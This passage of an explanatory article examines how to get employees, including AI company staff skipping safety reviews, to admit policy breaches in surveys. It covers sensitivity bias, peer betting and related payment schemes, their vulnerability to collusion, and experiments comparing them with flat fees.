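# Getting employees to admit breaches of safety policy: survey incentives, the evidence for them, and the costs of candour

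## Why breaches of safety policy are hard to measure by asking employees

Organisations that handle dangerous things set safety policies for their staff, such as which tests to run first, whose approval to get, and who must be kept out of a system. It is hard to measure how often staff break these rules, because a breach often does no visible harm and leaves no clear record, and the person who knows most about it is the one who did it. Asking that person is the obvious method, but it is unreliable, for reasons that survey methodologists have studied for decades. Economists have more recently proposed paying respondents in ways that make a truthful answer worth more to them than a convenient one.

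A company developing artificial intelligence (AI) might ask its technical staff, "In the last three months, did you run a model with tool access before the required safety review was complete?" A model with tool access can act through other software, such as by running code or browsing the web, instead of only returning text. In a typical breach, someone might start a run on Thursday evening, the reviewers clear it on Friday, and nothing goes wrong. But a rule that one employee in five breaks gives much less protection than a rule that one in a hundred breaks, and the two look the same from outside.

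Management, a regulator or an outside reviewer hired by the company might ask employees about breaches of safety policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap in knowledge that all of them face. By May 2025 twelve companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will keep the risks of their most capable systems acceptable. The people who carry out the framework know whether the company follows it, but almost nobody else does, not even senior management, the board or employees on other projects.

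System logs make a survey unnecessary when they show whether a breach occurred, but often they don't. A log may show that a run began at 18:40 with a code tool attached. To call that a breach, somebody must also establish that the rule required a review for this model with this tool, and when the reviewers finished, which they may have mentioned only in conversation. A run on an unmonitored machine leaves no entry. An outsider may also never see the logs. Of the three levels of review that Homewood and colleagues sketch, only the most thorough opens technical sources such as monitoring systems and codebases, while the middle one relies on documents and staff interviews.

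Employees who answer the survey question are disclosing their own conduct, whereas whistleblowers report what a colleague or the company has done. One well-documented report can start an investigation, and the whistleblower risks retaliation from the people accused. Employees who admit a breach in a survey implicate only themselves, and the surveyor needs only the share of staff who committed the breach, not their names. Asking staff what they have seen others do doesn't give that share, because ten people may have seen the same breach. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they had kept from upper management, but may also censor themselves. Both can happen whether employees are disclosing their own conduct or someone else's.

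### Where the missing admissions go

A respondent's private signal is what they know about their own conduct and the surveyor does not. The ground truth is what all the respondents really did. The admission rate is the share who say they broke the rule, and it is normally all that the surveyor sees. The first two terms come from *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025), which treats the signal as something that takes effort to obtain. People asked about the last three months have to think back and perhaps check a calendar, and they may decide not to.

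An invented example shows how nonresponse and false answers can lower the measured rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 staff broke the rule, so the true rate is 10%. Of the 900 who kept it, 270 answer the survey. Of the 100 who broke it, only 20 answer, because the topic makes them uneasy. The true rate among the 290 who answer is therefore about 7%. Of the 20 who broke the rule and answer, five click "no" without thinking back. One remembers the run but says "no" because they believe that a reviewer's "looks fine" counted as a completed review. Four say "no" out of embarrassment, and three because they fear that somebody will trace the answer to them. The remaining seven say "yes", so the admission rate is 2.4%.

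The surveyor cannot tell from the 2.4% which of these things happened, and they need different remedies. Promising anonymity does not help when an employee never tried to remember, nor does defining "complete" more clearly help someone who is afraid.

Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, give the standard account of why embarrassed or fearful respondents misreport. They reviewed survey research on topics such as illicit drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour, and concluded that misreporting on such topics is quite common and largely situational. Its extent depends on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report and on how the surveyor designs the survey. They also concluded that misreporting is more or less motivated, with respondents editing their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties. The effect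 of survey design is encouraging because surveyors can change the design to reduce misreporting among existing staff.

Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, a later set of slides, separates questions that are sensitive to ask from questions that are sensitive to answer. Asking for an income or a social security number bothers nearly everyone, while asking about marijuana bothers mainly those who use it. The question about the safety review is of the second kind, so it mainly bothers the people whose answers matter. Yan treats refusing the survey, skipping the item and giving a false answer as separate errors. She adds that respondents may edit an answer before giving it, besides misunderstanding the question or failing to recall the answer. The people who edit most are those with something to hide and those with more to lose. She also cites studies in which more educated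 respondents, and those with graver offences, under-reported more. This suggests that under-reporting could be a problem in surveys of AI developers, whose technical staff are mostly well educated, though the evidence comes from other populations and offences.

Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, warned that people with the most sensitive information may be the least likely to report it. According to the review *Privacy, Sensitive Questions, and Informed Consent*, the consent process, like the sensitive topic, can affect both who answers and how accurately they answer.

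Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, give the most usable test for when to expect respondents to hide the truth. Four conditions must hold together. The respondent must have some person or group in mind, believe that this person or group could work out the answer at least roughly, believe that they prefer a particular answer, and expect some harm from failing to give it. The paper names employers among those whom respondents may fear. The safety-review question easily meets all four conditions. The employee thinks of a manager, suspects that the manager can see the responses, knows that the manager would like a "no", and can imagine what would follow a "yes". If the theory holds, removing any one condition stops the hiding. Employees would still forget breaches, which Blair and colleagues count as a separate error unrelated to sensitivity.

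Blair and colleagues gathered thirty years of list experiments, in which respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, and compared the results with direct questions on the same topics. The gap was typically under 10 percentage points, and in some domains close to zero. A gap that small is reassuring for a common behaviour, but it can hide most cases of a rare one because, as they point out, the under-count is the true rate multiplied by the share of those concerned who deny it. If 6% of staff broke the rule and two-thirds of them deny it, the under-count is only 4 points, yet the survey has missed two breaches in three. Denial rates can be that high: Blair and colleagues cite Tourangeau and Yan's finding that 30–70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use under-reported it. For rare breaches, the share who deny is therefore the figure to worry about, and a survey alone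 does not reveal it.

### A survey at a British industrial company

A study of one British company gives an idea of the response companies can expect when they survey employees in the usual way. Lee, Lallie and Michaelides (2023), in *The Impact of an Employee's Psychological Contract Breach on Compliance*, surveyed staff at an industrial goods and services company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized listed firms. They sent an online questionnaire about the company's information security policy to 1,000 of its 3,021 UK employees, chosen at random. They received 265 replies, of which 206 were complete and valid. The paper mentions no payment for taking part.

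On a five-point scale of intention to follow the policy, the average was 4.74, and only three people scored below 3. Employees were asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I intend to follow the organisation's ISP" (the security policy), but never whether they had broken it. They may have been exceptionally dutiful, but almost anyone can agree with such a statement, including someone who recently shared a password.

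It also asked the same people whether the company would punish them severely if it caught them breaking the rules, and whether they would probably be caught. They leaned towards yes on both, with averages of 3.73 and 4.08. And it asked for their age band, gender, tenure, type of contract and whether they were managers, which together could narrow a reply down to very few people. The design therefore came close to creating all four conditions of Blair and colleagues.

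Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether employees who feel that their employer has broken its promises are less willing to follow the policy, not to count breaches. They found that these employees are slightly less willing, but warn that such lopsided answers could have distorted the results. A manager who read 4.74 out of 5 as evidence of compliance would be relying on a statement of good intentions from about a fifth of the people sampled, without knowing what the other 794 do about security.

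### What a flat fee pays for

The usual remedy for a poor response rate is money. A flat fee, paid for completing the survey whatever the answers, can bring in people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation. That addresses the first problem in the invented example but not the others, because the consequences for employees still depend on what they answer.

The effort cost of answering is the trouble of thinking back over three months. A "yes" also carries a stigma cost, the discomfort or loss of standing that comes with giving the disapproved answer, even if nobody acts on the admission. It carries a career cost too, the expected loss of job, pay, equity or prospects if someone traces the admission to the person who made it. The lying cost, the discomfort of knowingly giving a false answer, instead discourages a false "no". Baillon and colleagues include effort, stigma and lying costs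 in their model, but they keep the stigma mild and deliberately leave out cases where people have a strong reason to lie. The career cost at an AI developer may well be such a reason.

An employee paid a flat fee can click "no" without making the effort to think back. She isn't knowingly lying, because she hasn't found out the true answer. (Baillon and colleagues also assume that lying bothers people only once they have worked out their answer.) If she half suspects that the answer is "yes", she has a further reason not to check. Once she does remember a breach, she will admit it only if lying would bother her more than the stigma and the harm to her career combined. Doubling the fee would not change this, since she gets it either way.

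Many people answer flat-fee surveys carefully and honestly because they are conscientious, or curious, or dislike lying, and the surveyor is relying on their character. Surveyors could pay for accurate answers if they could check them, but then they would have little reason to ask. A side bet is meant to get round this problem by making payment depend on how other respondents answer the same question, so that the surveyor can settle it without knowing what anyone did. In the version that Baillon and colleagues call peer betting, a "yes" earns money if the share of "yes" answers turns out higher than a figure announced in advance.

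### When more admissions mean more truth

Researchers who test such a design without the ground truth usually compare admission rates. If staff admit more under one design than another, researchers take the answers under the first to be more truthful. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, call this the more-is-better assumption and think it is often legitimate. People who avoid an embarrassing answer lower the admission rate, so a design that overcomes the embarrassment should raise it. Baillon and colleagues reason the same way when they test peer betting on a question whose answers they cannot check, and say only that the payment should move answers in the expected direction.

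On this reasoning, a survey technique must raise the rate of admitted breaches to succeed, but a higher rate does not prove that it worked. The rate can rise because fewer people falsely deny a breach (false negatives) or because more people falsely admit one (false positives). To distinguish the two, Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 people online to play a dice game with a $2 bonus, which players could claim dishonestly. In one version, the researchers recorded the rolls and so knew who had cheated. They then asked players about cheating, either directly or through one of several techniques that disguise individual answers. One technique reduced false denials but also produced too many false admissions to ignore. Comparing only the totals would not have revealed this. Overall, none of the techniques performed better than the direct question.

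False admissions distort survey results most when the behaviour is rare, because the innocent then far outnumber the guilty. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 staff broke the rule. If everyone replies, 30 of the 100 admit it and 2% of the other 900 say "yes" by mistake, the survey counts 48 admissions. That is closer to the true 100 than 30 would have been, but more than a third of the 48 people did nothing wrong. Confusing instructions can cause such mistakes. *Nothing but the truth?*, a study of people crossing the street against a "Don't Walk" sign in front of children, acknowledges that this can happen with its own technique. A vague rule can also cause them, because an employee who thinks that every tool needs a review may confess to running one that needed none. A side bet could add more false admissions, since a person who expects many colleagues to say "yes" might say it for the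 money.

Treating a higher rate of admitted breaches as a sign of candour also assumes that embarrassment biases everyone's answers in the same direction. Höglinger and Jann give the example of men and women reporting their number of sexual partners, where the flattering answer may differ between the two. A team that prides itself on speed could have a similar problem if some members like to be seen as people who don't wait for reviews. A rate that rises from one year to the next may also only mean that more staff are breaking the rule. To attribute a higher rate to the survey design, the surveyor has to assign comparable staff at random to the old and new designs over the same period. Even then, the higher rate is better evidence of candour when the question is simple and staff have little reason to answer "yes" falsely.

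## The theory of paying by a bet on colleagues' answers

Under peer betting, employees who admit breaking a rule earn more if many colleagues admit it too, and employees who deny it earn more if few colleagues admit it. Baillon and colleagues designed the scheme on the assumption that people who broke the rule expect more of their colleagues to have broken it than people who kept it do. If that is right and colleagues answer honestly, employees can expect to earn more by telling the truth. Either condition can fail inside a company, and some arithmetic shows how far they can fail before telling the truth no longer earns more.

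### The rules of the bet

Before the survey opens, the surveyor announces the bet price, p, which is the yes-rate that everyone is supposed to expect. Suppose that it is 30%. Employees then answer the question about the safety review without seeing one another's answers. Once all the answers are in, the surveyor works out the actual yes-rate, r, and settles with each employee using a stake, π, which sets the size of the payments. (The letter is only a label here and has nothing to do with circles.)

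- Each employee who said "yes" gets (r − p) × π.
- Each employee who said "no" gets (p − r) × π.

If the stake is $100 and the actual rate is 36%, everyone who said "yes" wins $6 and everyone who said "no" loses $6. If all employees give the same answer, the surveyor cancels the bets.

The surveyor takes the other side of every bet, so the number of employees betting each way need not be equal. Baillon and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this arrangement. If employees bet against one another, anyone who found a colleague willing to take the other side would learn something about what that colleague had done, and might no longer want the bet. Since some employees must lose, the surveyor can give everyone an opening balance and deduct losses from it.

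The idea of drawing out private information with a side bet goes back to Crémer and McLean (1988), who studied auctions. When bidders' private valuations are correlated, each bidder's own valuation is a clue to the others'. A seller who knows the pattern can attach side bets to the bids so that honest bidding pays best, and can in theory capture the profit that bidders would have made by keeping their valuations secret. Peer betting makes the side bet the main incentive and keeps it simple enough to explain in a survey. Bidders also want the object for sale, whereas respondents in the basic model of Baillon and colleagues gain from what they know only through the bet. An employee with a breach to hide has a reason to lie that the basic model leaves out, so the extended model, which includes stigma and lying costs, is the relevant one for safety surveys.

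### Why the true answer is the better bet

An employee who broke the rule has evidence about how common breaches are that her colleagues lack. Whatever led her to break it, perhaps slow reviewers or a Friday deadline, probably affects other people too, so she should raise her estimate of how many broke it, while someone who kept the rule should lower theirs. Psychologists first took this tendency to generalise from oneself for a bias and named it the false-consensus effect. Baillon (2017) points out in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* that later work reconciled it with Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how to revise beliefs in the light of evidence.

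Suppose that before considering their own conduct, all employees are as unsure of the breach rate as if they had seen the records of ten colleagues, three of whom had broken the rule. This belief is a Beta(3,7) distribution, which has an average of 30%, so the surveyor sets the price at 30%. An employee who broke the rule counts herself as an eleventh record and expects a breach rate of four in eleven, or 36.4%, while one who kept it expects three in eleven, or 27.3%. If everyone else tells the truth, these two employees' expected payments at a stake of $100 are as follows.

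| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | +$6.36 | −$6.36 |
| Kept the rule | −$2.73 | +$2.73 |

Truth-telling is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by lying if they expect the others to be truthful. The employee who broke the rule expects only 36% of people to have done so, but "yes" is still her better bet because the price is 30%. Schemes that simply reward agreement with the majority would push her towards "no".

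How much she learns from her own conduct depends on how unsure she was at first. If employees held the same 30% expectation as firmly as if they had seen 100 records, her own breach would raise it only to 30.7%, and she would expect to earn 69 cents from a true "yes" instead of $6.36. This makes the price awkward to announce, because a surveyor who publishes last year's rate from a large, careful survey gives everyone a common starting point but leaves them less to learn from their own conduct. Baillon and colleagues suggest publishing an earlier rate when people can't be sure it still holds.

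### How large a stake an admission needs

For an employee who remembers a breach, saying "yes" instead of "no" turns an expected loss of $6.36 into an expected gain of the same size, a gap of $12.73 before rounding. Against this she sets the stigma cost of the admission, a, and the lying cost of a false denial, d. Baillon and colleagues show that she prefers to admit the breach when

a < d + 2π(q₁ − p)

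where q₁ is the yes-rate she expects after taking her own breach into account. In words, the stigma must cost her less than the lie would, plus twice the stake times the rise in her estimate.

They intend this only for mild stigma, but the algebra also works if *a* is a career cost. If admitting the breach would certainly cost the employee $50,000 and lying doesn't bother her, the stake must be about $393,000. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance of that loss, her expected cost is $500 and the stake need only be about $3,900.

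No employer could run the $393,000 version, even though nobody would receive the full stake, which is multiplied by a difference between two percentages. If 40% of employees had broken the rule, each employee who truthfully denied breaking it would owe about $39,000. If everyone told the truth, the surveyor should also expect to pay out an average of $15,000 per employee. At the lower stake, an employee who truthfully denied breaking the rule would lose about $390 if 40% had broken it, which an opening balance could cover. Reducing the chance of anyone tracing an admission from 100% to 1% therefore has the same effect as multiplying the stake by a hundred.

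Paying employees can reveal their answers, because anyone who knows the yes-rate and sees whether an employee won or lost can work out what she answered. Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that making payments may mean breaking anonymity, which would raise the stigma cost. In their study, only the recruitment platform knew respondents' names and only the researchers knew their answers. A company that paid the winnings through its own payroll would lose this protection.

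The formula also assumes that the employee takes part. If she can ignore the survey without penalty, she will compare admitting a breach with doing nothing, which earns zero, rather than with a false "no", which loses her $6.36 on average. Admitting the breach is then worthwhile only if the stigma costs her less than $6.36, half the earlier limit. A flat fee for completing the survey can make up the difference, so it is still useful alongside the bet.

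### Whether it pays to remember

Employees who don't have the answer ready can think back, at an effort cost of c, or just click something. Someone who clicks without thinking expects the actual rate to match the price, so on average she neither wins nor loses. Baillon and colleagues find that thinking back and then answering truthfully is worthwhile when

c < π[p(q₁ − p) + (1 − p)(p − q₀)] − p × a

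where q₀ is the yes-rate that an employee expects after finding that she kept the rule. The bracket averages the gain over the two things she might remember. The last term is the stigma cost times the 30% chance that she will have something to admit.

In the example, the condition is c < $3.82 − 0.3a. An employee who feels no stigma will put up to $3.82 worth of effort into thinking back. If an admission would cause her $5 worth of discomfort, she'll put in only up to $2.32 worth, and once the discomfort reaches $12.73 she won't think back at all, however easy it is. The lying cost doesn't help here, because it applies only to people who have checked. Nobody lies knowingly in this model. People who would not want to admit a breach avoid finding out whether they committed one, and give the respectable answer. The lying cost does help to keep an employee honest if she can't help remembering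 the run on Thursday evening.

The incentive to think back shrinks when breaches are rare, because employees are then unlikely to remember anything that would change their answer. If they expect a rate of 2%, and are as unsure of it as in the example, a stake of $100 makes the effort worth 36 cents. Many of the rules a safety team cares most about are ones it hopes almost nobody breaks.

### What employees must believe about one another

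Everyone, including the surveyor, must expect the same yes-rate before considering their own conduct. Baillon and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though it is weaker than the usual one in this literature, which requires people to agree on how likely every possible rate is. They think it plausible when a question is so new that 50% is the natural guess, when people have seen an earlier result, or when they have no idea and accept the surveyor's figure. But employees often do have an idea, and the bet can then reward them for lying. If the price is 30% but an engineer believes that only about one colleague in ten breaks the rule, her own breach might raise her estimate to 18%, and she would then expect to earn $11.82 from a false "no". Another engineer, who kept the rule but thinks that half the company breaks it, might lower his estimate to 45%, and he would expect to earn $15.45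 from a false "yes".

Peer Truth Serum, a related scheme, has much the same weakness. It pays people when their answer matches a colleague's, and pays more when that answer was expected to be rare. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proves the scheme truthful only when the published expectation is close to what respondents privately believe.

People tend to underestimate how often others depart from a social norm, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. For this reason, Baillon warns that his own betting scheme, a forerunner of peer betting, will not work well for questions about shameful behaviour. Someone who broke the rule may still expect more breaches than someone who kept it, as the false-consensus effect predicts, but if both expect fewer than the price implies, both will bet on "no". Announcing the price might correct their beliefs if they trust the surveyor's figure.

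Respondents must also have had the same chance of breaking the rule. A recruiter who never runs models learns nothing about engineers from her own clean record. For this reason, Baillon and colleagues recommend betting within homogeneous groups and restricted their own survey to students. Employees who consider themselves exceptional are a problem even in a homogeneous group. An engineer who thinks she alone had a good excuse for skipping the review won't conclude that others skipped it.

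The proofs also assume that people are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payment. Cautious employees will find the bet less attractive than its average payment suggests. If they have to take part and dislike risk strongly enough, they may all prefer to give the same answer without thinking, because the surveyor then cancels the bets. Baillon and colleagues doubt that aversion to losses would matter much for the small sums typical of surveys, especially if respondents start with a balance, but their argument does not cover stakes of thousands of dollars.

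High stakes could also do harm by leading people to look for information beyond their own experience, as Baillon and Xu (2021) point out in a footnote to *Simple bets to elicit private signals*. An employee who stood to gain $390 might well ask around the office.

### When colleagues deny together

The theory so far assumes that everyone else tells the truth. Suppose instead that employees expect only 5% of the company to admit a breach, when the price of the bet is 30%. If 5% do admit one, then at a stake of $100 each person who denies a breach gains $25 and each person who admits one loses $25. In a company of 1,000, the surveyor pays out a net $22,500, mostly to people who would have given the same answer without the bet.

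This can happen without anyone organising it. In the example, an employee who broke the rule expects 36.4% of her colleagues to have broken it too. If she thinks more than 17.5% of those rule-breakers will deny it, the yes-rate she expects falls below the price and "yes" becomes a losing bet. Expecting some colleagues to click "no" without thinking also lowers that rate. The margin is thin, since the denial rates for drug use that Tourangeau and Yan reported were all above 17.5%.

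The surveyor can allow for this by setting the price at the rate at which people usually admit to breaking the rule, instead of the rate the surveyor believes to be true. If 70% of those who broke the rule habitually deny it, the price would be 9% instead of 30%. An honest "yes" would then be profitable on average again, but it would earn only $1.91, compared with $6.36 among honest colleagues. Baillon and colleagues used the previous week's answers as the price in their survey, which partly makes this correction.

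Employees who coordinate their answers can earn more than those who drift into denial independently. The cancellation rule is meant to make unanimous answers worthless, but one dissenter is enough to get round it. If 999 of 1,000 employees say "no" and one says "yes", each of the 999 receives $29.90. They could easily compensate the one who lost $29.90, and all of them would still earn far more than the average $3.82 that honest answers would bring. Conspiring to say "yes" would pay even more, nearly $70 each, but it is hard to imagine anyone joining with a career at risk.

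Other schemes of this type have the same weakness. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 of them and concluded that none fully resists collusion. Gao and colleagues (2014), in one of the experiments he describes, tested peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their report predicts somebody else's. Online workers played a simple version over many rounds and soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. A comparison group on fixed pay reported more truthfully. Lehmann notes that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that telling the truth took no effort, both of which favoured fixed pay. Even so, a company that surveyed the same staff every quarter would give them repeated chances to learn to coordinate their answers.

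*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposes penalties for unanimous answers to make the truthful outcome stand out. Baillon similarly argues that when people can't discuss their answers, they will naturally settle on the true one because it comes to everyone's mind first. This is persuasive for a question about life satisfaction, but less so when an employer asks about rule-breaking, because "no" comes to mind at least as quickly as the truth.

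Talking and working together also spoil the bet among people who don't intend to collude. The theory assumes that an employee's own conduct is her only private evidence about how colleagues will answer. If she kept the rule but watched five colleagues break it, she has better evidence than that and should bet on "yes", which would be a false admission. Someone who broke the rule but knows from conversation that nobody else did should bet on "no", which would hide the breach. A surveyor can limit these effects by having everyone answer on the same day, but employees will still know what they learned about each other over months of working together.

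Settling the bets against the company-wide rate limits what a team can gain by colluding. Eight people among 1,000 can move the rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is worth 80 cents to each of them at a stake of $100. But pooling the whole company mixes engineers with recruiters, which breaks the assumption that respondents are alike. If only a few dozen people run models with tool access, the surveyor must choose between a group that is too mixed and one that is small enough to collude.

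### What a small team does to the formula

Baillon and colleagues prove their results for an infinitely large group, in which no single answer affects the yes-rate. In a team of five, each answer moves it by 20 percentage points, so anyone who says "yes" raises the value of their own bet.

Suppose a member of a five-person team kept the rule and expects the other four to be honest, with the same beliefs and stake as in the earlier example. If she truthfully says "no", she expects to lose $1.71, partly because the other four will quite often say "no" too, and the surveyor will then cancel bets she would have won. If she falsely says "yes", she expects to gain $10.77. The false admission remains the better bet in any group of thirteen or fewer, provided she attaches no stigma to it. In a team this small, the scheme would therefore reward innocent people for confessing, and a manager might mistake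 the resulting admission rate for candour.

The surveyor could fix this by leaving each person's own answer out of the rate used to pay them and dropping the cancellation rule. But then, if everyone on a team said "no", they would each collect $30.

### Bayesian markets, top-flop betting and choice-matching

Several related schemes avoid some of peer betting's assumptions. In the Bayesian market that Baillon proposed in 2017, employees answer "yes" or "no", and the surveyor then draws a random price between 0 and 100%. Employees who said "yes" can choose to buy an asset at that price, and those who said "no" can choose to sell one. The asset is worth the final percentage of "yes" answers. The surveyor therefore doesn't need to know what percentage employees expect, but the employees must still start from roughly the same beliefs.

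The surveyor trades with the sellers only if most would-be buyers accept the price, and with the buyers only if most would-be sellers accept it. If everyone says "no", there are no buyers, so nobody earns anything. The rule also makes partial denial less profitable, because the few who said "yes" won't buy at a price of 30% if they expect only 5% of people to say "yes". For groups as small as four, Baillon bases each person's asset on the answers of three randomly chosen others, and cancels the trade if those three all give the same answer.

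The random price makes the incentive much weaker. Given the beliefs in the earlier example, honest employees trade only when the price falls between 27.3% and 36.4%, which happens about once in eleven draws. At a stake of $100, a true answer is worth 41 cents more than a false one to someone who broke the rule, compared with $12.73 more under peer betting. Baillon recommends his markets for information that takes effort to recall but isn't sensitive. He expects them to work less well when respondents suspect that someone will use their answers against them.

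Top-flop betting, introduced by Baillon and Xu, replaces the announced price with a comparison. In their example, a call centre's customers bet on whether the employee they spoke to will get a higher or lower satisfaction rate than another employee picked at random. In a safety survey, half the staff might get a question about reviews and the other half a question about access limits. An employee asked about reviews would bet on whether breaches of the review rule will prove more common ("top") or less common ("flop") than breaches of the access rule. The other employees' bets would decide the result. Someone who skipped a review has reason to choose "top", so the bet itself serves as their answer.

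The prize is a fixed sum, so employees need only pick the likelier winner, and their attitude to risk doesn't affect their choice. They may also disagree about how common breaches are. But before considering their own conduct, each must expect people to break the two rules equally often, and employees usually know which rules their colleagues ignore. In a variant called threshold betting, employees bet on which of the two results will exceed a set figure. This variant relaxes the assumption that the two results are independent. Baillon and Xu show that people who can communicate could all win the top-flop game every time, by having everyone asked about reviews choose "top" and everyone asked about access choose "flop".

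Choice-matching goes back to asking the question outright, but adds a second task that the surveyor can score. In *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues describe paying respondents both for their own performance on that task and for the performance of everyone who gave the same answer to the question. The task might be to forecast the share of employees who will answer yes. An employee who broke the rule should expect others who broke it to make forecasts like hers, which she will think more accurate than the rest, so she expects to earn more by admitting the breach. The surveyor need not know the expected rate, and the question can have more than two possible answers. However, respondents have twice as much to do, and they must believe that people who share their answer also do best on the second task. In a Warsaw survey that Lehmann discusses, researchers asked what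 residents would pay for solar panels and used spending on reforestation as the second task, assuming that people who valued one would value the other. Only 54% of participants shared that assumption, and 25% thought that people who valued one more would value the other less.

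## Experiments comparing bets on others' answers with flat fees

Baillon and colleagues tested peer betting in two online experiments in 2020. In one, people could do a tedious task to improve their answers, and the researchers could see who did it. In the other, students answered questions about breaches of Covid-19 guidance, and nobody could check the answers. The bets made people put more effort into their answers. They also seem to have made some students more willing to admit a breach, but the extra admissions could have other explanations.

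### The ball experiment

In May 2020 the researchers recruited 210 students, all US citizens, through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each student did ten tasks. Each task showed two boxes, each holding 100 balls coloured yellow or blue. Students knew how many balls of each colour the two boxes held in total and that the left box held more than half of the yellow ones, but they didn't know the exact contents of either box. A virtual coin flip had made one box the "actual box", and students had to pick a box.

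Before picking, students could earn a clue by counting the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros. Those who counted correctly saw the colour of one ball drawn at random from the actual box. A yellow ball made the left box more likely, and a blue ball the right. Students could also skip the counting and guess. The counting represents the effort of recalling the last three months, and the ball represents whatever a person then remembers.

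Three groups did the same tasks for different pay.

- The flat-fee group got £3.25 whatever they picked.
- The accuracy group got £3.25, plus 20p for each correct pick and minus 20p for each wrong one.
- The peer-betting group got £3.25, plus or minus their winnings on each pick. With 120 yellow and 80 blue balls in total, the price was 60% for the left box and 40% for the right. If 82% of the other students picked the left box, picking it won 22p and picking the right box lost 22p.

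The bet rewards counting because other students' picks also depend on the balls they draw. If the left box is the actual one, more than 60% of the draws should be yellow, and more than 60% of students should pick left. The researchers chose 20p for the accuracy group to keep the two incentives about equal. A student who thought all the possible contents equally likely would expect the actual box to win between 15p and 25p under peer betting, depending on the task. But one ball is a weak clue, so counting would be worth only around 10p to that student in the example above.

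The published estimates suggest that students paid a flat fee still did the counting about 72% of the time, compared with about 88% under peer betting and about 94% under accuracy pay. Baillon and colleagues put the gain from peer betting at 14 to 16 percentage points, depending on which other factors they adjusted for. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 5 to 27 points without adjustments and from 4 to 25 with them. The gain from accuracy pay was 23 points, with an interval of 13 to 33. Peer betting, which does not use the correct answers, therefore produced nearly two-thirds of the gain from accuracy pay.

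Most students in the peer-betting group understood the rules. At the start, 57 of the 70 correctly answered a quiz question about how their bonus worked, and 66 did so at the end. Excluding those who failed the second time barely changed the results.

These results are evidence only about effort, because nobody has a reason to hide the colour of a ball. Students who had drawn one usually picked the matching box in all three groups, even when they were paid a flat fee and gained nothing by it. In the invented company with 1,000 staff, the results are therefore relevant to the five rule-breakers who clicked "no" without thinking back, but not to the seven who remembered the breach and were too embarrassed or afraid to admit it.

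It also provides little evidence about what a larger stake would do. Lehmann credits Baillon and colleagues with finding that higher rewards strictly increase truthfulness, but that result comes from their theory, and neither experiment varied the stake. The closest thing to a test is that the expected bonus ranged from 15p to 25p across tasks, and students did not count significantly more often when it was higher.

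Their actual winnings were even smaller. The boxes were more alike than a student would have guessed, and the peer-betting group earned on average only 9p more than the flat fee over ten tasks. The students couldn't know this while they were working, but employees who took the same survey every quarter would find out how little their effort had earned them.

### The Covid-19 survey

For their other experiment, Baillon and colleagues wrote eight statements about situations that British Covid-19 guidance advised against or prohibited in the autumn of 2020. Students living in the UK marked whether each statement had been true of them in the last seven days. Examples were that they had shared a lift, that they "may have stood" less than two metres from the person in front in a queue, and that they had been at a social gathering with more than six people from outside their household. The researchers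 chose the UK because its distancing guidelines were the same nationwide.

To set a starting price for the bets, the researchers paid 50 students a flat £3 in "week 0", beginning on 19 October, to report how often each situation had happened to them. Another 642 students took part in the following two weeks, each only once. The researchers had planned a further week but stopped when the second wave of the pandemic brought stricter measures that made the questions less applicable.

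In weeks 1 and 2, they assigned students at random to one of three arms.

- Students in the flat-fee arm got £1.75 and saw only the statements.
- Students in the past-rate arm also got £1.75, but below "True" and "False" they saw the percentage of people who had chosen each answer the week before.
- Students in the peer-betting arm saw the same percentages, which were now the prices of their bets. They got £0.75 and an opening balance of £1, and bet on each answer at a stake of £1.

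The past-rate arm tested for a side effect of announcing a price. A student who reads that 76% of people stood too close in a queue may find it easier to admit doing the same, with or without a bet.

Half the students in each arm saw statements about situations that had happened "at least once", and the other half "at least twice". Each combination of arm, version and week had 52 to 54 students. Week 1 prices came from week 0, and week 2 prices came from the peer-betting students of week 1. The table gives the average price and the average share of "True" answers across the eight statements, calculated from the published prices and estimates.

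| Version and week | Average price | Flat fee | Past rate shown | Peer betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least once, week 1 | 41% | 32% | 37% | 43% |
| At least once, week 2 | 43% | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| At least twice, week 1 | 21% | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| At least twice, week 2 | 23% | 26% | 29% | 29% |

On the "at least once" statements, peer betting raised admissions by 10 to 11 points over the flat fee in week 1. The interval was 5 to 17 points before adjusting for differences between students and statements, and 4 to 16 after. In week 2 the gain was 8 to 9 points, with intervals of 1 to 15 and 1 to 16. On the "at least twice" statements, the estimated gains were 2 to 4 points in week 1 and 3 points in week 2, and all the intervals included zero.

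Baillon and colleagues conclude that students under-report unsafe conduct in ordinary surveys, and that peer betting leads them to report more of it. They suggest that the money might outweigh the discomfort of answering "True" or make students think back more carefully.

Response times were meant to help separate the two. In week 1, betting students took about 2.6 seconds longer over each "at least once" statement than students on a flat fee, who typically took 6 to 8 seconds. They also took nearly two seconds longer than students who merely saw the past rate, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This fits with more careful recall. But in week 2, betting students were no slower than past-rate students, and their admissions were still higher. In week 1 of the "at least twice" version, betting students spent about 2.5 seconds longer on each statement but admitted hardly any more.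 Time spent therefore does not explain the admissions well. A slow answer may also reflect working out the bet or distraction, and Baillon and colleagues concede that the measure may be too noisy for strong conclusions.

### Why more students answered "True"

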